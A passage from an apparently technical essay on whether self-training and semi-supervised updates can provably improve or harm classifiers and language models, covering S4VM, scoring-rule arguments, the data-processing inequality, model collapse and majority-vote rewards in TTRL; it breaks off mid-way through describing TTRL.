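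Suppose a supervised classifier labels three sums as correct. One candidate separator labels only the first as correct, and another labels only the third as correct. With λ = 3, the value in Li and Zhou's main experiments, S4VM changes only its prediction for the second sum, because both candidates label it incorrect. This adds one right prediction if either candidate is true. But if the first two sums are in fact correct and the third is not, the number of right predictions falls from two to one.

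Li and Zhou tested S4VM on 23 data sets with two types of classifier. A standard semi-supervised support vector machine was significantly less accurate than the supervised one in 12 comparisons with 10 labelled examples and in 17 with 100. S4VM was never significantly less accurate than the supervised one, and it was significantly more accurate in 12 comparisons with 10 labelled examples and in 14 with 100. The average gains were small. For linear classifiers with 10 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 71.8%.

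The theorem does not explain this record, because its main condition rarely held. The best separator on each list, picked using the true labels, was only 74% accurate on average in the same setting. It would have been 100% accurate if every list had included the true labelling. Li and Zhou point out that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they suggest that S4VM benefits from combining several classifiers, as ensemble methods do. "Never significantly worse" also leaves room for small losses. In a slower version of S4VM, average accuracy on the house-votes data set fell from 87.0% to 85.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

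Without that hedging, a wrong assumption about low-density boundaries can consistently make a model worse. In Krijthe and Loog's experiments, a semi-supervised support vector machine that looks for one low-density boundary lowered the error rate from 22% to 17% on an artificial data set, and did no worse than the supervised version in any of the 100 runs. On the BCI data set, it raised the error rate from 28% to 36% and did worse in 99 runs.

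Testing the assumption first may not help much, because Mey and Loog conjecture that it would probably take as many labelled points as learning a good classifier directly. They also note that S4VM could work with other assumptions, since it uses an assumption only to form the list of candidate labellings.

Another option is to allow every labelling but give a weaker guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a "safe" estimator that needs few assumptions and is always at least as efficient as the supervised estimator it starts from. Efficiency here measures how much the estimates vary across large samples, so the guarantee does not rule out a higher loss on a particular data set.

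### Models that also describe the inputs

*Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) keeps the worst-case guarantee over all labellings, but for a different type of model. Its method applies to generative models, which assign a probability p(x, y) to an input and its label together, whereas logistic regression models only the label given the input. The method is "contrastive" because it measures the gain in log-likelihood over the supervised model, and "pessimistic" because it maximises this gain under the least favourable soft labelling. As with squared loss, returning the supervised model gives a gain of zero, so the log-likelihood on the full training data is never lower than the supervised model's, whatever the true labels are.

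Loog proves that the gain is almost always strictly positive for linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of inputs with its own centre but the same shape as the others. In a fitted model, the average of the class centres, weighted by class size, equals the average of the inputs it was fitted to. Suppose the labelled inputs average 3 and all the inputs together average 4. Any labelling of the full data then gives a model whose centres average 4, while the supervised model's centres average 3. If the inputs vary continuously, the two averages are equal with probability zero, so almost always no labelling can reproduce the supervised model.

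This argument doesn't require the clouds to describe the data well. When the model is wrong, self-training and related methods for generative models can get much worse as unlabelled data are added, but Loog's guarantee on the training data still holds.

In experiments on 16 data sets, with 1,000 runs on each, the log-likelihood on the training data improved in every run. It also improved on held-out data in all but two of the 16,000 runs, although the theorem does not cover new data. The average error rate usually fell too, but it rose on the training data for a set of spectrometer readings and a set of heart scans. For the heart scans, it did not fall on held-out data either.

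The log-likelihood can rise without any improvement in classification because it has two parts:

ln p(x, y) = ln p(x) + ln p(y | x).

The first part measures how well the model describes the inputs, and the second how well it predicts their labels. Loog's guarantee applies to the sum. Log loss depends only on the second part, so it could get worse while the total log-likelihood improves. He thinks the very large gains in his experiments probably came from a more stable estimate of the clouds' shape, which the method could base on all the inputs instead of a few labelled ones.

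## Which impossibility results carry over to language models

Krijthe and Loog proved their theorem for linear classifiers with two possible labels. A language model isn't linear, can give any number of different answers, and usually hasn't reached the minimum of any training loss. Whether the theorem applies to language models depends on which of these differences matter to the proof.

### The assumptions behind Theorem 1

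The proof of Theorem 1 compares each point's score before and after the update. It doesn't depend on how the classifier computes those scores, so every step remains valid if the output of a deep network replaces xᵀw. Krijthe and Loog call the restriction to linear classifiers "not a real restriction" and adopt it to keep the exposition simple. The proof doesn't use convexity either. Their second theorem does, to ensure that a point with zero slope is a minimum. The loss of a deep network can have zero slope at points that are not minima, so that theorem does not carry over as it stands.

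The proof needs a decreasing loss, and log loss qualifies because it falls as the probability of the right answer rises. The proof also assumes that the baseline uniquely minimises the loss on the labelled data. A network's minimiser is never unique, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. This is the smaller difficulty with the assumption, since a strictly decreasing loss makes uniqueness unnecessary.

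The larger difficulty is that a deployed language model need not minimise the labelled loss. Developers train it in several stages with different objectives, and often end a stage before its loss reaches a minimum. An update can then lower the labelled loss by more than it could possibly raise the loss on the unlabelled points.

The earlier logistic example shows how. The labelled point is x = 1 with y = +1, and the labelled loss, including the penalty, is lowest at w = 1. Suppose training stopped at w = 0.5 and the unlabelled point is at x = 0.1. Moving the weight to 1 lowers the labelled loss by 0.060. The loss on the unlabelled point falls by 0.024 if its label is +1 and rises by 0.026 if it is −1, so the total loss falls with either label. The update is therefore safe in the worst case, but the gain comes from finishing the supervised training, which doesn't require the unlabelled point.

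A closed loop has no labelled set to improve on, so we only need to consider its effect on the unlabelled questions. A more general argument applies to those questions, regardless of how the baseline was trained.

### An argument from scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Predd, Osherson and colleagues give the example of squared error in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). If someone announces probability x for an event, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is 60% and announces 60% expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Announcing 65% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.2425.

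A scoring rule is strictly proper if announcing one's actual belief always gives a lower expected penalty than announcing anything else. Squared error and log loss are strictly proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 from announcing 60%, 0.47 from announcing 65%, and 0.40 from announcing 100%.

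Now let p(y) be the probability that a language model gives to answer y before an update, and p′(y) the probability afterwards. These are probabilities of final answers, so each one adds up all the texts that end in that answer. Let S(p, y) be the penalty when y is the true answer. If the true answer were a random draw from the old model's own distribution, the expected change in the penalty would be

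Σ p(y)·[S(p′, y) − S(p, y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If S is strictly proper, this is positive whenever p′ differs from p. A sum can only be positive if at least one of its terms is, so there is some answer, to which the old model gave a probability above zero, for which the update raises the penalty. Choosing such an answer for every question that the update affected gives a labelling under which the total penalty rises. No change to the answer probabilities is therefore worst-case safe if every labelling is possible.

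For log loss, the expected change is Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/p′(y)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p′. In the running example, the update raised the probability of 102 from 0.60 to 0.95 and lowered the probability of 28 from 0.30 to 0.02. Treating the two questions as independent, the four labellings come out as follows:

| True answers | Probability under the old model | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change |
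|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 and 60 | 42% | 0.43 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| 102 and 28 | 18% | 0.86 | 1.98 | +1.12 |
| 92 and 60 | 28% | 0.64 | 1.51 | +0.87 |
| 92 and 28 | 12% | 1.06 | 3.45 | +2.39 |

The average change, weighted by the old model's probabilities, is a rise of 0.57. Krijthe and Loog's second theorem is the same result for logistic regression: if the correct labels follow the classifier's own probabilities, any update makes the classifier worse on average. The scoring-rule argument extends this to any model that assigns probabilities to answers.

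### Accuracy and squared error

A simpler argument is enough for accuracy. As with linear classifiers, the old model's most probable answers might all be correct, in which case changing any of them would lower accuracy. For pass@1 and pass@k, the probabilities of all the answers to a question add up to one, so an update that raises some must lower at least one other. If the true answer loses probability, both measures fall.

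However, the averaging argument doesn't work for pass@1, because one minus the probability of the right answer is the absolute-difference penalty, which isn't proper. If the true answers in the example followed the old model's probabilities, the update would raise expected pass@1 from 55% to 64%, even though it would also raise expected log loss. If a model's probabilities are accurate, it is therefore possible to guarantee that an update will improve pass@1 on average, but not log loss, because no change can lower its expected log loss.

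Squared loss allowed safe improvements for linear classifiers because their scores can lie outside the range between the two targets, −1 and +1, where moving a score towards one target also moves it towards the other. A probability always lies between its two targets, 0 and 1, so moving it towards one moves it away from the other. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.12 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.36 to 0.42 if it doesn't.

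Language models can't overshoot because their last step converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The exception for squared loss therefore does not apply when the loss measures error in the model's probabilities.

### Inconsistent answers can be improved safely

There is another exception, which concerns questions whose answers are logically connected. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that 391 is prime and, when asked separately, a 50% probability that it is composite. Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Changing them to 60% and 40% has the following effect on the total squared error:

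| Truth | 70% prime, 50% composite | 60% prime, 40% composite |
|---|---|---|
| 391 is prime | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 391 is composite | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The error falls in both cases, even though the update used no label. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, which relied on an opponent who could freely choose the answer to each question. Here the opponent can't make both statements true or both false.

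In their proof of the general result, Predd and colleagues call a set of forecasts coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world produces all of them. Any change to a coherent set raises the total penalty in at least one possible state. For every incoherent set, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible state. They find this set by moving to the nearest point in the convex set of coherent forecasts, much as the projection method did for least-squares classifiers. Their result covers every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, with penalties added across events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the benefit of coherence holds under much weaker conditions than additivity.

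This guarantee needs no labels, and it applies to a language model whenever its answers to related questions conflict. But it covers only those questions, and an ordinary training step would change the model's answers to other questions too. The improvement can also be small. After the update, the model still assigns a probability above 50% to 391 being prime, although 391 equals 17 × 23.

### How much the argument rules out

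The scoring-rule argument shows that a harmful labelling exists for every update, but not that updates usually do harm. Its average assumes that the true answers follow the old model's probabilities, but a real model may be systematically under-confident or over-confident.

On each of a large set of questions, a model might give one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Raising the first probability to 95% lowers the average log loss if the first answer is right more than about 82% of the time. The update therefore does harm if the model's original probabilities were accurate, because the first answer would be right only 60% of the time, but it helps if the model was under-confident enough.

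Mathematics questions also have only one correct labelling. An opponent may choose 92 as the answer to 17 × 6, but the only correct labelling in the running example is 102 and 28. A procedure that worked out both answers correctly and moved all the probability to them would certainly lower the log loss, even though nobody outside the model had supplied a label.

Proving in advance that such a procedure is safe, though, requires showing that it gets the sums right. Any guarantee needs a premise that connects questions to their true answers. The premise might be that the most frequent answer is right at least 82% of the time, that a particular method of calculation is sound, or that a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Each premise excludes some labellings, as the low-density assumption did for support vector machines. A rule based only on how often each answer appears in the samples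 has no such premise, because an answer can get six votes out of ten whether it is right or wrong.

For some questions, no amount of computation would let a model rule out the alternative answers. If it has never seen a record of a village's population, for example, every plausible figure remains possible, and the worst-case argument applies in full.

### Results about the number of labels

Other negative results in semi-supervised learning concern how many labelled examples a learner needs, rather than whether an update makes a given model worse. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked whether unlabelled data could reduce that number if nothing is known about the labels. They gave the semi-supervised learner the exact distribution of the inputs, which it would not have in practice.

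In their simplest case, inputs lie on a line, and those to the left of an unknown threshold are labelled positive and the rest negative. A supervised learner can place its threshold at the rightmost positive example. A learner that knows the distribution of inputs can place it between the rightmost positive and leftmost negative examples, with half of the probability between them on each side. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labelled examples are enough for the first method and about 185 for the second. As the required confidence increases, the saving approaches a factor of two.

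For any smooth distribution, no method can do much better than that. Stretching or compressing the line can turn one smooth distribution into any other without changing the order of the points, so its shape gives no information about where the threshold is. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for every class of classifiers, the saving is at most a constant factor, which may depend on the class.

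*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) largely confirmed this for noise-free labels and classes with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). A supervised learner that is allowed twice the error needs more labels than a semi-supervised one by a factor of at most roughly the VC dimension. For some classes with an infinite VC dimension, the saving in labels has no limit. According to Mey and Loog, the corresponding question for noisy labels was still open in 2020.

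*The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) gives an example in which unlabelled data help a lot. Each input is a string of n bits, and its label equals one of those bits, but the learner doesn't know which. One bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the others are almost always 0. A learner who knows this distribution needs to consider only two hypotheses, because copying any of the rare bits gives nearly the same labels. The number of labelled examples it needs doesn't depend on n, whereas without knowing the distribution it needs a number that grows with the logarithm of n. But if every possible way of labelling the inputs is allowed, knowing the distribution gives no such advantage, because the learner can't infer the labels of unseen inputs from the labels it has seen.

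The larger gains also depend on how much unlabelled data the learner has. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) prove in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that unlabelled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable if the number of unlabelled points is a fixed function of the number of labelled ones. They also construct learnable problems in which a finite unlabelled sample makes the error fall exponentially with the number of labels, instead of as the inverse of its square root.

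These results have little direct bearing on whether self-training can harm a language model. They compare the best possible learners on the hardest problems, starting from scratch. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, a method that ignores the unlabelled data is perfectly safe, though it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Other methods can greatly reduce that number on average and still make some models worse. For a network with billions of weights, a limit proportional to the VC dimension is also too loose to rule out any gain of practical interest.

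They do show that particular methods can do harm even when their assumptions seem to hold. In one example, the inputs come from two bell-shaped clusters, each with its own label. Placing the threshold where the inputs are sparsest gives about 21% error, compared with 17% for the best threshold.

### When questions carry no information about answers

An argument that Mey and Loog attribute to Matthias Seeger's work in 2000 is about evidence rather than the number of labels. Suppose that one set of parameters, μ, determines which inputs occur, and another, θ, determines the label of each input. If μ and θ are independent before any data arrive, the joint probability of the parameters and the data is

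P(μ)·P(θ)·Π P(x | μ)·Π P(y | x, θ).

The first product runs over all the inputs and the second over the labelled ones only. An unlabelled input adds a factor that involves μ but not θ, so it can't change what a Bayesian reasoner believes about θ. For example, learning that an exam contains many two-digit multiplications doesn't help anyone work out 17 × 6.

The conclusion depends on μ and θ being independent. Mey and Loog cite a 2009 analysis by Hansen, in which unlabelled data can matter if the model has parameters that affect both the inputs and the labels. They also discuss a causal version of the argument, published by Schölkopf and colleagues in 2012. The distribution of the inputs can contain information about the labels if the label causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms, but not if the input causes the label.

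A mathematics question determines its answer, so it falls in the category where unlabelled data does not help. But people often write questions with the answer in mind, and an exam setter may choose the numbers to give a neat result. The independence assumption is therefore only approximately true of questions written by people, and these questions may contain a little information about their answers even when unlabelled.

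This source of information disappears when the model also writes the questions. Balcan and Blum (2005) observe that when a learner already knows the distribution of the inputs, unlabelled data is useless because "you can just generate it yourself". A model that writes its own questions is in this position because its weights already define the distribution the questions come from. Training on the questions may still change the answers, since the same weights produce both, but that connection is a feature of the model and not evidence about the world.

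Seeger's argument is about an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion the labelled data support. Krijthe and Loog present their squared-loss result as a counterexample to the broader claim that unlabelled data can't help a classifier that models only the labels. Language models are even further from the ideal reasoner, because they often fail to use what they have learned. More computation may help them use it.

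### The data-processing inequality

The most general of these limits is the data-processing inequality from information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. By the inequality, if Z is computed from Y without any further input that depends on X, then I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a loop in which a language model writes both the questions and the answers. Let X be what the model is supposed to learn, and Mₜ the model after round t. They assume that generation and training use no signal about X other than the model itself, and that any random choices are independent of X. It follows that

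I(X; Mₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Mₜ),

so no round can add information about X. This holds for any update rule that satisfies the assumption. If X is the result of an election held after the model's training data ended, for example, no number of rounds will reveal it.

The inequality is much less informative about mathematics. The product 17 × 6 is not random, so its mutual information with the model is zero before and after any update, and the inequality holds trivially.

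Mutual information also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that always answers "no" when the truth is "yes", and "yes" when it is "no", contains complete information about the answers but gets every question wrong. An update that reversed its answers would raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%, and a second reversal would lower it back to 0%. Neither update would change the mutual information, so the inequality can't distinguish between them.

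*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) centres on the difference between having information and being able to use it. One example is a list in which exactly one entry is marked, with every position equally likely. The complete list determines the position, which amounts to 10 bits of information if there are 1,024 entries. But someone who has time to inspect only half the entries gains 5.5 bits on average. With more time they would learn more, although the list stays the same. Similarly, a large number determines its factors, but finding them may take a great deal of work. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality sets a ceiling, and that methods below it can differ greatly in what they find.

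Self-training can therefore improve a model's reasoning without violating the inequality, for example by making the model more reliable at a calculation it sometimes gets right. Qi and colleagues' closed loop on logic puzzles raised accuracy on larger puzzles without any outside signal.

The inequality also doesn't explain why such loops often get worse later. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds with R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model sets questions for another. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked in round 4 and had declined by round 15. But according to their appendix, the loop checked its answers against the true ones. That is a signal from outside the model, so the inequality's assumption did not hold, and a lack of outside information cannot explain the decline.

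## Retraining on the model's own unselected outputs

The simplest update rule has no selection step. The model answers each question, and training makes all its answers more probable, whether right or wrong. On average, this update does not change the model.

### Why the average update is zero

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let ∇ denote the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to the model's weights. Training on a sampled answer y moves the weights in the direction ∇ln p(y), which makes y more probable. The model produces y with probability p(y), so the average direction is

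Σ p(y)·∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first equality holds because the slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p. The last two hold because the probabilities add up to one for any weights.

Suppose the model answers 17 × 6 with 102 in 60% of tries and 92 in the other 40%, and a single weight controls the choice through a logistic function. Training on a sample of 102 pushes the weight up by 0.4 units, and training on a sample of 92 pushes it down by 0.6. The average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

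*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for a model's choice of each next fragment of text, and calls naive self-training a "fixed point". The derivation doesn't use the correct answer, so the result is the same whether the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The result also matches the earlier finding that retraining a logistic classifier on its own probabilities leaves it unchanged.

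In practice the sample is finite, and the pushes don't cancel exactly. Ten samples might include 102 seven times instead of six, and training then moves the model towards 102. Nothing in the next round corrects this, because the new samples come from the new probabilities, so the model drifts at random.

### A hundred samples per round

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. In each round we draw 100 answers and refit the model so that its new probability of answering correctly, p′, is the share of correct answers among them. The average of p′ is p, so expected pass@1 stays at 0.9 after any number of rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this process for any starting probability and sample size.

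The product p(1 − p) measures how varied the answers are. It is 0.25 when the two answers are equally common and zero when the model always gives the same one. The variance of p′ is p(1 − p)/100, and subtracting it gives the average diversity after one round:

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p)·(1 − 1/100).

Each round removes 1% of the remaining diversity on average, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100 = 0.366). Every run eventually reaches a round in which all 100 samples agree, after which the model always gives that answer and further rounds can't change it. Since the average of p across runs is still 0.9, 90% of runs end with the correct answer and 10% with the wrong one.

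Expected log loss rises in every round. A fall in p from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.118 to the loss, but a rise from 0.9 to 1 removes only 0.105, so random movement in both directions makes the average worse. Strictly speaking, the expected loss is infinite after one round, because there is a 1 in 10^100 chance that all the samples are wrong and p′ is zero. The log losses in the table use 0.001 in place of a probability of zero. The figures for 100 rounds, except for pass@1 and diversity, use a standard continuous approximation of the process.

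| Expected value | Start | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate of the most probable answer | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Log loss | 0.105 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Diversity, p(1 − p) | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0 |

Whether this rule makes the model worse depends on the measure. Expected pass@1 is guaranteed not to fall, though one run in ten ends with a model that never gets the question right. Log loss and pass@8 are certain to get worse on average. Averaging over many questions can hide the change. If 1,000 such questions drifted independently, overall pass@1 would stay close to 90%, but the model would end up always getting about 100 of them wrong.

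Larger samples slow the drift. With eight answers per round, about half of the diversity would be gone after five rounds, whereas with 1,000 answers per round, 90% would remain after 100 rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning usually stops well before the model matches each sample exactly, so it should drift more slowly than these figures suggest.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a similar loop because they expected future models to train on web text written by earlier ones. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Rare events disappear first, and later the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute collapse to sampling noise, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and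 training procedures that fit it imperfectly.

Their theory assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. They show that if the set of possible answers is finite and the model fits its samples perfectly, the model eventually produces only one answer. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. They also analyse a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose mean and variance are re-estimated from a fixed number of samples in each generation. The variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

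In almost every run the distribution shrinks towards a point, yet the expected squared error of its mean grows without limit. If the original variance is σ² and each generation has n samples, that expected error is kσ²/n after k generations. It keeps growing because the variance estimate is unbiased, so its average over all runs stays at σ² even though it dwindles in almost every run. Increasingly rare runs with enormous variances keep the average up. Suresh and colleagues show that in almost any single run the mean settles at a finite value.

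Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per text fragment, from 115 to 34. Each later generation trained on continuations written by the previous one. Perplexity on real text rose over the generations, although the models still learned part of the task. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

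The models in this experiment generated text by beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and returns a highly probable one. The zero-gradient rule applies to text sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the experiment is an imperfect test of it. Some of the decline may come from beam search's bias toward probable text.

The theory also doesn't establish how long collapse takes. Suresh and colleagues address this for a model that learns only how often each word occurs, again with new data replacing the old. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). With a million words per round, a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurred once has a 1% to 3% chance. For the Gaussian, the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number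 of samples per round. They conclude that forgetting would be slow if training resembles these ideal estimators and samples are large.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not usually throw away their old data. They compared two ways of retraining, one that replaces the data in each round and one that accumulates it by adding new synthetic data to the original set and all earlier synthetic data.

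Their theorem concerns linear regression with d independent inputs, T examples per round and label noise of variance σ². Let c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), which is the first model's expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. After n rounds the expected errors are

- replacing: c·n
- accumulating: c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c·π²/6, or about 1.64c.

The data from round i make up a fraction 1/i of the set when added, so their noise adds only 1/i² times the original squared error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original if each round's data replace the previous data, and 1.63 times if the data accumulate. If each round instead produces a larger but purely synthetic data set, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the size of the data set alone doesn't explain why the error stays bounded when data accumulate.

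Bounding the error doesn't guarantee that the model gets no worse. Under accumulation, the expected error still rises in every round and can end as much as 64% above that of the first model, which trained on the original data alone. The bound also requires keeping the original labels, which may not be available in a closed loop that starts from a finished language model.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, starting a new model from scratch in each round. Log loss on held-out stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. Part of that difference came from the larger size of the accumulated data sets, which also meant more training steps. When the researchers let the purely synthetic sets grow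 at the same rate, the models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment measures distance from a fixed reference, not from human writing. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. Its test loss still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained only on real data. It proposes weighting real and synthetic data differently, which requires knowing which is which.

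Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop that requirement. They study a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are estimated from all the data accumulated so far, without distinguishing real samples from synthetic ones. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean never falls and never exceeds twice its starting value. If some real data do arrive, the estimates converge to the true values exactly when the sum of rₜ·wₜ over all rounds is infinite, where rₜ is the fraction of batch t that is real and wₜ is the batch's share of the whole pool after it is added.

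Any fixed fraction of real data satisfies this condition, even 1%. With batches of constant size, wₜ shrinks like 1/t, and the real fraction can fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough, for example as 1/ln(t + 2). A fraction that falls as 1/√t shrinks too fast to satisfy the condition.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much when 99% is. The error can also rise before it falls. If training starts with 20 real samples and each round adds 10 more, 90% of them synthetic, the error first rises by 25%. A model that will eventually converge to the truth can therefore be worse than the baseline for many rounds.

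A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a more pessimistic theorem, under which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. This is compatible with the bounds above, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. The survey also describes a 2025 critique arguing that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, and that many of the catastrophic cases depend on unrealistic training set-ups.

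### When a model's outputs return as examples

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) take a different theoretical approach in *Language Generation with Replay*, studying whether any learning procedure could cope with its own outputs reappearing in its data. They model this as a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known class. In each round, the adversary reveals either a valid string or a string the generator produced earlier, without indicating which. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid strings that it has not yet seen among the examples.

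Whether replayed outputs do harm depends on when the generator has to succeed. Under the strictest requirement, called uniform generation, the same number of distinct examples must be enough for every language in the class. In this case, replayed outputs are harmless and don't increase the number of examples needed. The generator repeats the first example it received until it has seen enough distinct examples, so the adversary has no invalid output to replay.

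If the number of examples may depend on the language, replay can make success impossible. Suppose the language is either all the positive integers or every integer up to some unknown positive n. After seeing 1 to d, for a large enough d, the generator has to start producing new positive integers in case the language is all the positive integers. The adversary then replays each of them. The same sequence could have occurred if the language were every integer up to d, which would make all of these outputs invalid, so no generator can meet the requirement for both languages.

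Racca and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, in which the adversary eventually reveals every valid string and the time to success can depend on the order in which it reveals them. Replay is then harmless for every countable class of languages, but not for all uncountable ones. If the generator must specify a whole language of valid strings, rather than produce one string at a time, replay can cause it to fail even when the class is finite. These guarantees apply to procedures designed to handle replay. They ensure that outputs are eventually valid and new, but do not cover pass@1 or log loss at any given round.

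### Sampling temperature

The zero-gradient result requires samples drawn in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Developers often change those probabilities with a temperature setting T, which makes each answer's probability proportional to p(y)^(1/T) instead of p(y). A temperature below 1 favours answers that are already probable, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Training on samples drawn at either temperature moves the model towards the altered distribution.

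In the running example, where the correct answers are 102 and 28, applying the temperature to whole answers and training until the model matches its samples has these results:

| | Original | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 102 | 60% | 69% | 55% |
| Probability of 28 | 30% | 16% | 40% |
| Average pass@1 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Average log loss | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.76 |

The higher temperature helps here only because the model is too confident in a wrong answer. If the model had given 28 a probability of 70%, the lower temperature would have improved both averages. Temperatures multiply when the update is repeated, so three rounds at 0.5 are equivalent to one at 0.125, which raises the probability of 102 to 96% and lowers that of 28 to about 0.1%. In the TinyStories experiments with replacement, log loss rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

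Zhang and colleagues tested altered sampling on six language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They changed the temperature and truncated the distribution so that each model could choose only among its more probable next tokens. Each model wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and was then trained on those solutions. The researchers removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and never ran the code.

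On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, all six models improved in pass@1. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, with pass@1 rising from 42.4% to 55.3% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. Changing the original model's temperature without training it gave at most 43.5% pass@1. Some scores fell. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 on an older version of the benchmark dropped from 83.4% to 82.1%.

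Zhang and colleagues propose that code contains two kinds of position. At some, only one continuation is right, and truncated training removes the small probability of choosing a wrong one. At others, such as the start of a function, several approaches would work, and a higher temperature keeps them all available. A single temperature setting has to be a compromise between the two kinds, whereas training can change each differently.

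Correct solutions don't seem to be the main source of the gain. In one test the team sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the output contained no usable code. Training on this output still raised pass@1 to 48.1% with the best combination of training length and test temperature, and with truncation at test time.

These results show that training on unselected outputs can improve a model, but they give no guarantee. The mathematics describes where the probability moves, but whether this improves the model depends on whether the removed fragments are mostly mistakes. The experiments cover only a single round of sampling from a fixed model, and *SynthSentry* (2026) cites earlier work in which code models got worse under repeated self-training.

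### Filtering

Removing some of the outputs also breaks the zero-gradient result. If a filter keeps answer y with probability s(y), the average direction of training becomes

Σ p(y)·s(y)·∇ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y)·s(y).

The sum on the right is the share of the model's answers that pass the filter, so training pushes the model toward answers that pass. If the filter drops long answers, for example, the model learns to give short ones, whether or not they are correct.

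When a question has one right and one wrong answer, pass@1 rises only if the filter keeps the right answer more often than the wrong one. A checker that accepts only correct answers meets this condition on every question where the model sometimes succeeds. A filter that keeps the most frequent answer meets it for 17 × 6 but not for 8 + 4 × 5, where that answer is wrong.

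## Rewarding the answer the model gives most often

A filter that keeps only the majority answer works like a reward for giving it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the questions it will later face in the test, though not on their answers. For each question, one round goes as follows:

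1. The model writes 64 solutions, sampled at random.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Half of the solutions go into training, with a reward of 1 if their answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
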